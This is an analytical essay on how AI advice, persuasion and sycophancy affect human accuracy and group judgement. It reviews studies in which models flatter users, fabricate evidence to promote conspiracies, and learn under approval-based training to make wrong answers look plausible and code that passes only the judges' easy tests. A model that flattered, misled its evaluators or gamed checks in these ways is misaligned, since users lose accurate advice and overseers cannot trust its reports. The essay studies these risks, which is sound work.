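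These losses are small, at most about 1.3 percentage points when this person fully trusts the AI, even if the AI knows nothing she doesn't. In this model, whenever advice makes her less accurate than she would be alone, she is still more accurate than the AI. Double-counting can therefore explain why advice sometimes hurts, but not how someone could end up less accurate than both the AI and her unaided self. That requires wrong advice to be more convincing than correct advice.

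The data Kong and colleagues fitted also point away from excessive trust. Crowdworkers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an answer from one of two 2024 models. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. With the weaker model, the workers did slightly better than a simulated rule that combined their stated confidence with the AI's record on each question. The paper says this is probably because the workers could read and judge the AI's reasoning. This is evidence that people can sometimes tell good advice from bad, at least on exam questions they have just answered themselves.

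If she and the AI tend to fail on the same questions, *p* and *q* both shrink, because there are fewer disagreements in which advice could help or hurt. In the extreme case where she knows everything the AI gets right, with *h* at 80% and *a* at 75%, *p* is zero and *q* is 5%. Taking 70% of the wrong advice would then lower her accuracy by only 3.5 points. Shared errors limit the damage when one person consults one AI, but they can increase it when many people consult the same AI.

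### When everyone asks the same AI

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any one voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, with 101 independent people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This was the first jury theorem. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) call such theorems the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to reach correct decisions.

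If all 101 people follow an AI that is right 70% of the time, each becomes ten points more accurate, but the majority becomes 28 points less accurate because the vote now counts one opinion 101 times and is right only when the AI is. Each person would still be correct in saying that the AI was better than their own judgement. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan about organisations that all score people with the same algorithm. Using the shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

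People don't have to follow the AI every time for this to happen. Here is the same group at different levels of uptake, with right and wrong advice equally persuasive:

| Uptake | Each person is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | 94% |
| 30% | 63% | 72% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

Most of the loss of accuracy occurs while uptake, *u*, is still low. When the AI is wrong, a person is right only if she started out right and did not switch, which has a probability of 0.6 × (1 − *u*). Once uptake passes one in six, that probability is below a half, so the majority will usually be wrong whenever the AI is, and adding voters makes this more likely.

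Mathematicians studied this situation long before chatbots, with an "opinion leader" in place of the AI. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) reviews that work and restates its results as correlations. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two people's votes is the square of the chance that each follows the leader. The threshold of one in six then corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03, which would be hard to notice.

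A defender of AI has two good replies. First, an AI that was right more than 98% of the time would beat even the independent crowd, and AI is already that accurate on some kinds of question. Second, the independent crowd is an unrealistic standard, rather like the flawless human expert in the nirvana fallacy, because real people read the same newspapers and repeat the same myths. If one common influence that was right 60% of the time produced a correlation of 0.1 between the voters, the majority would be right about 61% of the time, and following the AI would make it more accurate. Several separate influences would reduce the majority's accuracy less than one would, so the loss from a shared AI depends on how independent people were to begin with. That loss matters only where people pool their judgements, as in elections, committees and peer review.

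Asking different AIs would restore some independence if they made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while for human forecasters it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models can seem to agree too much simply because some questions are hard for all of them.

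Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid part of this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Part of the excess must come from wrong options that seem plausible to everyone. More worryingly, the more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so errors may not become more independent as models improve.

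Modest correlations between advisers matter most when someone treats their agreement as proof. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000. That is still rare, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the chance by a factor of 10,000.

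Spiro tested whether AI has already made human judgements more alike by comparing the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch. There was no clear shift towards the models' answers beyond a general shift towards the truth. However, the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

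### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats advice as a single recommendation that a person accepts or rejects. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fits chatbots badly. A conversation has many turns, an answer can be partly right, and a chatbot may shape how someone frames a question before she has formed her own answer. Four of the formula's omissions matter most here, because each can make a person less accurate than either she or the chatbot would be alone, even if she finds wrong advice no more convincing than correct advice.

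People often ask an AI in order to save effort, and someone who expects help may think less carefully. The woman who is right 80% of the time alone might be right only 65% of the time in her first answer when a chatbot is at hand. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time and she takes half of its advice, right or wrong, she ends at 70%. The proof above still holds, but only relative to the 65%, and she should compare her result with the 80% she would have managed without a chatbot. The saved effort also has value, and for choosing a film it may well be worth a few points of accuracy.

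The formula still holds when there are more than two options, as long as she ends up with either her own answer or the AI's, because swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change her accuracy. But she may settle on something in between. On the five-point scale that Bean and colleagues used, someone who favours seeing a doctor tomorrow and hears that she should call an ambulance might compromise on going to a clinic tonight. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, with independent mistakes, they are both right on 60% of questions. If she compromises on every disagreement, she gets every question wrong where only one of them was right, and at best gets right the 5% where both were wrong, so her accuracy falls to 65% or lower. Compromise works much better for quantities, such as a guess at someone's weight, where the average of two estimates is often closer than either.

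She may also misunderstand the advice, which may partly explain why good advice did not help people in Bean and colleagues' study. If she misreads a fifth of the answers on two-option questions, she gets the right message only 65% of the time from an AI that is right 75% of the time. With an uptake of 80%, her accuracy falls from 80% to 68%.

Finally, the formula counts every mistake equally. Imagine 1,000 nights of wheezing, of which 100 are real emergencies. The woman and the chatbot would each miss 20 emergencies, but different ones. She would make 180 needless trips to hospital, and the chatbot would recommend 230. Like many people, she prefers to hear that she can stay in bed. When she had planned to go in and the chatbot tells her to wait, she agrees 60% of the time, but when she had planned to wait and it tells her to go, she agrees only 20% of the time. If the chatbot would spare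 her 130 of her own needless trips and suggest 180 new ones, the results are as follows, with a missed emergency counting as much as 20 needless trips:

| | Missed emergencies | Needless trips | Total mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman alone | 20 | 180 | 200 | 580 |
| The chatbot alone | 20 | 230 | 250 | 630 |
| The woman with the chatbot | 28 | 138 | 166 | 698 |

With the chatbot's help, she makes fewer mistakes than she or the chatbot would make alone, but she comes to more harm than if she had followed her own judgement every night, or the chatbot's every night.

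## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive and what it does to accuracy

To apply the formula for assisted accuracy to real people, researchers need to know how often people follow an AI's correct advice and how often they follow its wrong advice. If a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure both rates by telling a model which answer to argue for and counting how many people adopt it. Most persuasion experiments use political questions, which have no correct answer. These experiments can still show what makes an AI more persuasive, and researchers can check whether its factual claims are true.

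### What made the models more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The team counted 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once. As in the debater study, people rated a policy statement before and after a conversation, here with a model instructed to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

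The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them 41% more.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were 3.50 points apart, although they were about the same size and differed only in their post-training. Post-training is what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

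The team then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Fine-tuning open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made almost no difference. The team had more success with a separate reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.32 points to the open-source models' baseline of 7.3 but only 0.63 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

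With a reward model choosing its replies, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg concluded, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that people can tune very small models to match huge proprietary ones. This slightly overstates what the small model can do alone, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

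The choice of strategy mattered about as much. The team gave each model one of eight instructions, and the most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own views before arguing. Personalising the messages, by giving the model or the reward model details such as the listener's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points. This is mildly reassuring, because much of the public worry about AI persuasion has been about messages tailored to the individual.

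The methods that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of factual claims in the conversation. When instructed to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested.

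### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

To check the claims, the team used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 of them and a version of it with web search to score each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated well with the AI's (0.84 out of a maximum of 1). However, the team chose messages spread evenly across the range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation, and took them all from the older GPT-4o. The differences between conditions are therefore probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

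Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average, against the bare instruction | −16 for the newer GPT-4o; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
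| Reward model choosing the replies (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, which could be chance | +4.9 |

Size was an exception. Among open-source models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Persuasion rose from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, so a listener would hear roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. Whether the listener ends up better informed depends on whether they can tell which claims are inaccurate.

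These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, so the inaccuracy could be a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Telling one large model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others.

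The fabrication test is weaker evidence than the comparison across conditions. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more false claim in every 40, so the experiment could hardly have detected even a large persuasive advantage for false claims. Even if the by-product explanation is right, an accidental falsehood misleads a listener as much as a deliberate one.

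The accuracy of a model's claims is also not quite the same as its reliability. A chatbot can support a sensible policy with a bad statistic, and nobody has a list of the correct positions on the 707 issues. Still, the trade-off shows that a developer who makes a chatbot more convincing can unintentionally make it less truthful in the same step.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims is what persuades people, an AI should have an advantage over anyone who has to type them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose comparison of AI with laypeople and debaters is discussed earlier, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Those people did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

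The human persuaders could win cash bonuses of £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. They included laypeople, debaters, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI beat the tournament winners by 5.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 such conversations.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

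Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages closed the gap. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 59 words and took nearly two minutes. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it lost 4.2 points, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The restriction cut several things at once, including the number of words, and gave listeners longer to think of objections, so it can't prove that the claims were what persuaded them. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness and was a better predictor than the number of words. The AI seems to have argued about as well as an expert, but much faster.

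A defender of the dilemma could find some support in this, since it suggests that the AI persuades much as people do but can keep going for longer. Some of the models were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But an AI's speed alone gives it more influence than a person who is wrong just as often.

### Whether persuasion by facts is good news

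Stafford gives an optimistic reading of this research in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay from December 2025. Stafford argues that models change minds as people always have, with evidence and argument, and that relevant facts matter more than the psychological tricks people worry about. On this view, someone arguing against the truth is at a disadvantage because the facts support the other side. If models start inventing facts, Stafford expects people to trust them less and the models to become less persuasive. Stafford also points out that human reason has survived thousands of years of books full of lies.

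Stafford is right that AI persuades through information. The 2026 experiments strengthened the evidence for that link, but they also made the essay's suggestion that models would not reach superhuman persuasiveness out of date. The claim that persuasion by facts favours the truth is harder to defend, because it follows only if listeners respond to whether the facts are true and not merely to how many there are.

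Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found little sign that listeners notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

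In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version had similar effects. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard the case against, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

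The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. It reduced belief by 11.0 points, almost the same as before, but now increased belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

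This result helps to reconcile the studies. Lying can be useful even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, because someone defending a false conclusion probably runs short of true evidence and can make up more. In these experiments, the truth had the advantage that Stafford hopes for only when the persuader had to be honest, so the listeners were not the source of that advantage.

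A persuader can also mislead with accurate statements. In the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, apparently because the model selected suggestive facts and left out their context. Persuaders may not usually rely on this alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, they almost never used misleading statements without also telling outright falsehoods, and people told falsehoods about as often as the AI did. However, the judges in that study often disagreed about which statements were misleading, and misleading truths are designed to be hard to spot.

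Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points when Costello and colleagues told them to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect and the smallest share of false claims, 41% against more than 80% for the others, which is another sign that false claims are not what makes a model persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a persuasive model that resists promoting falsehoods, but most of the models tested did not resist.

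Other results are also encouraging. In the experiment on GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the conspiracy, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also much more likely to say they would post against a theory online than for it. A correction straight after the conversation brought belief below where it had started. But a correction requires somebody who knows the answer, and the woman with asthma has nobody with her to correct the chatbot.

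### Persuaders arguing for right and wrong answers

Stafford also hopes that people will stop listening to an AI that proves unreliable. Of these experiments, the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tests this best, because its questions have known answers. An earlier version of the paper made the claim without qualification in its title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The "when" reflects a second experiment, with a second model, that complicated the finding.

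In the first experiment, people answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and near-future events. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn money for succeeding, and quiz takers for answering correctly.

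| Help received | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone scored 70.2%. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised scores more than the human persuaders did when it was right, and lowered them about twice as much when it was wrong.

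These figures allow a rough estimate of uptake, meaning how often advice changed people's answers. People working alone got 29.8% of questions wrong, and Claude's right advice recovered 12.2 points of that, an uptake of about 41%. Its wrong advice cost them 15.1 of the 70.2 points they had got right, an uptake of about 22%. For human persuaders, the estimates are 26% and 11%. All of these are loose, partly because nobody yet knew the answers to the forecasting questions, so the "right" side there was the one that followed a recent trend. But they suggest that people were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, whoever gave it. Compared with human persuaders, Claude increased the uptake of right advice by about half and nearly doubled the uptake of wrong advice.

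By design, the human persuaders and Claude were each right half the time, no better than chance on two-option questions. Yet their advice did surprisingly little harm to overall accuracy. People averaged 70.2% with human persuaders, the same as when they answered alone, and about 69% with Claude, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

It did more harm to people's sense of how much they knew. Quiz takers working alone were 66.5% confident on average, a little below their actual score. With Claude, their average confidence was 78.9%, but they were no more accurate. Someone that overconfident sees less reason to look for a second opinion.

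The same numbers support the defence of AI when the AI is accurate. If Claude had been right nine times in ten and people had followed it at the same rates, it would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points, compared with 6 for equally accurate humans. If it had been right around 55% of the time, it would have left their accuracy unchanged, and most people now use chatbots that are far more accurate than that on trivia.

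The second experiment used DeepSeek v3, which beat the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers but not when arguing for right ones. The AI advantage on right answers therefore depends on the model. DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 points when it argued for right ones. People scored about 70% alone, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. The comparison with humans is less clean than in the first experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned people only to DeepSeek or to a solo quiz.

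Liu and colleagues thought that confident words, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", explained part of Claude's persuasive advantage. That may have been true only of models at the time. The newer models that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested used fewer confident words than people did, and also fewer words of doubt. Wording did not explain these models' advantage.

The AI's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead shrank by about 0.8 points per question. Nearly all the decline came from people following wrong advice less often, while right advice stayed as persuasive as before. Stafford would predict this pattern, which is the most encouraging result in this research.

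However, the quiz made it unusually easy to grow suspicious of the AI, because the researchers warned people that its advice might not be helpful and it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Users of a chatbot that is wrong once in twenty questions have far fewer chances to notice its errors, and whether they learn from those chances may depend on being told the right answer afterwards.

### How far the results apply to ordinary use

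In all these experiments, someone told the AI what to argue for. People who ask a chatbot about a headache are usually talking to a system with no assigned side, and its mistakes may sound different from arguments it was told to make. So the quiz shows how persuasive a model can be when it is wrong, but not how often that happens.

The participants were also paid volunteers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute doubts that people would choose to have such long, dense political conversations outside a survey. This is a strong reason to be sceptical of forecasts that chatbots will swing elections. It applies less to advice, because someone who asks a chatbot a medical question has already decided to listen to it.

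The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to 2,782 people after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This fading removes most of the concern about a single conversation that changes a political opinion, but a mistaken belief could harm the woman with asthma even if it lasted only until morning.

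It is less clear how changes of opinion turn into action. In the same research, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not change behaviour most, and supplying information, which changed opinions, showed no such effect on actions. Persuasion by facts may therefore explain what people say they believe better than what they do.

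A chatbot can become more persuasive without being instructed to persuade, because the ordinary training on people's preferences described earlier also uses a reward model.

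## Sycophancy and training on human approval

Because human raters miss some errors, training on their approval can make a chatbot's mistakes harder to spot. It can also encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. In both cases the chatbot may become more convincing while its reliability stays the same or falls.

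### How approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 mistakes, 30 are obvious and 10 are subtle. Raters reject the obvious mistakes but approve everything else, because they can't tell a subtle mistake from a right answer. The model's approval rate is therefore 70%. The developer then trains it to win more approval, and the rate rises to 90%. Two very different changes could produce that result:

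| | Right answers | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| After learning more right answers | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| After learning to make mistakes look plausible | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

Suppose a model learns to make its mistakes look plausible, so that raters accept 75% of them instead of 25%, but it becomes no more accurate. If a real gain in accuracy would raise its ratings by the same amount, training on those ratings doesn't favour the real gain, and the model will tend to learn whichever is easier. That may well be giving the right answer when a question is within its ability, but when the question is too hard, making a more plausible mistake is probably easier.

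Users who miss the same mistakes as the raters will then follow the chatbot's wrong advice more often, although a test of its accuracy would show no change. Training could also make the chatbot less accurate. Most people reject the correct solution to the Monty Hall puzzle, so training on their approval could teach the chatbot to give the popular wrong answer instead.

### The early experiments

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in the best-known early study of sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. The assistants also tended to back down when a user questioned a correct answer. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

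To find out whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, the team analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. All else equal, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was one of the best predictors of which answer they chose. But they also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

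The team then wrote pairs of answers to 266 misconceptions. One answer agreed convincingly with the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging answers to someone else's question, so the wrong answers didn't flatter them. They couldn't look anything up, and they probably found some of the wrong answers convincing. The test was severe because the team had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

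Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested more directly whether training on approval makes mistakes more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. One small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Another wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language Python judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run it. All the judges earned more for judging correctly.

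The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a general reward model based on ratings from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots, or one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests. In all three cases, the models' true accuracy barely changed.

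| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. In programming, for example, approval and judging errors both rose by about 14 points, whereas approving more correct programs would have reduced errors. In terms of the formula for assisted accuracy, training raised the uptake of wrong advice and barely changed the uptake of right advice, though the comparison is loose because the judges didn't commit to an answer first. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than a coin toss, partly because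 the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

The trained reading model invented better evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the students thought of. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

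When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved, and these models misled judges much less than those trained on approval. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem. But the models were small, and the judges had little time. The programming reward also almost guaranteed a gap between approval and accuracy, because it depended only on two easy tests. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for a current chatbot, whose developer can use stronger raters and many problems with checkable answers.

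### Where sycophancy comes from

Research from 2026 suggests that raters' liking for flattery only partly explains why chatbots flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Much of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on human preferences, and that stage often added little or nothing. The most sycophantic training datasets were all collections of example conversations, which the models had learned to imitate earlier. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of human preferences and found that people favoured validating answers only slightly, and often when the user deserved agreement.

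Sharma and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2023, when they found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Human approval may still matter earlier in training, because people choose the example conversations and may prefer ones that sound agreeable. The newer findings also don't affect the experiment on reading and programming, which measured whether mistakes fooled people, not whether the model agreed with them. The findings do weaken arguments like the one in *Epistemic Traps* (2026). *Epistemic Traps* derives sycophancy mathematically from feedback that rewards agreement. The derivation may be sound, but it is less clear how strongly real feedback rewards agreement.

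Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that sycophancy might be profitable even if nobody rewarded agreement. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is on some subjects, and a user wonders whether it is as reliable on hers. Suppose she expects a diet to take off 2 kilos, and the chatbot finds evidence pointing to 12. A very reliable chatbot should answer close to the evidence, perhaps 11, while a less reliable one should stay closer to her expectation and answer 7. An answer nearer her expectation therefore reveals a less reliable chatbot, which gives the company a reason to make answers further from her expectation than the evidence warrants.

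A company can benefit from making its chatbot sycophantic if users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A weak chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth, so every check hurts its reputation, and the company does better if the answers stay close to what the user already believes. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. The proof doesn't show that any company reasons this way, but it suggests that unbiased raters would not remove every incentive to flatter, because users create one by checking surprising answers more often.

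### Why a sycophant's agreement is weak evidence

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a sycophantic one depends on what the user believes. This matters even when two chatbots have the same error rate. Suppose the woman with asthma judges correctly on 60 nights out of 100 whether she needs urgent care. She can consult either of two chatbots, each of which is right on 70 nights. The first makes ordinary mistakes. The second repeats her opinion half the time and otherwise gives independent advice that is right 80% of the time.

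| Nights out of 100 | Ordinary chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when she is right | 42 | 54 |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Disagrees when she is right | 18 | 6 |
| Disagrees when she is wrong | 28 | 16 |

The sycophantic chatbot confirms her mistakes twice as often as the ordinary one. She is right 78% of the time when the ordinary chatbot agrees with her, but only 69% when the sycophantic one does. That isn't much better than the 60% she gets right on her own.

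The sycophantic chatbot also contradicts her less often when she is right. If she is equally willing to switch to right and wrong advice, the two chatbots leave her equally accurate. But the sycophant's agreement is weaker evidence that her answer is right. If she treats it as a second opinion, she will be too confident, and she may not ring the nurse who would have corrected her.

Even a perfectly rational person can be misled by a chatbot if she misunderstands how it chooses what to tell her. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider someone who tells a chatbot her theory and gets back examples that fit it. If she assumes the examples are a fair sample, each one makes her more confident, but they bring her no closer to the truth because the chatbot chose them to fit her theory.

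*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts undecided between two claims. In each of 100 rounds, she says which one she leans towards, and the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her latest opinion, making it up if necessary.

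The researchers counted how often she became 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten raised the risk. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention.

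In another version, the user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. Her risk was far lower. It was still higher than that of a user with an impartial chatbot, unless the sycophancy was frequent enough to notice easily. When the chatbot could use only true facts, its sycophancy was harder to detect, and it misled her more often than a chatbot that made things up.

The paper's title makes this sound worse for rational people than it is. The user who fared badly thought her chatbot was impartial when it wasn't. Probability theory implies that a user who starts undecided, and whose beliefs about chatbots are right on average, can become 99% sure of a falsehood no more than about 1% of the time. That would still be a lot of people if a billion used such chatbots. The simulated user also had no other source of information, while real users can ask a friend or look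 something up.

### What agreeable chatbots do to their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most influential experiments on real users, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers, mostly on personal questions, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that they did, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

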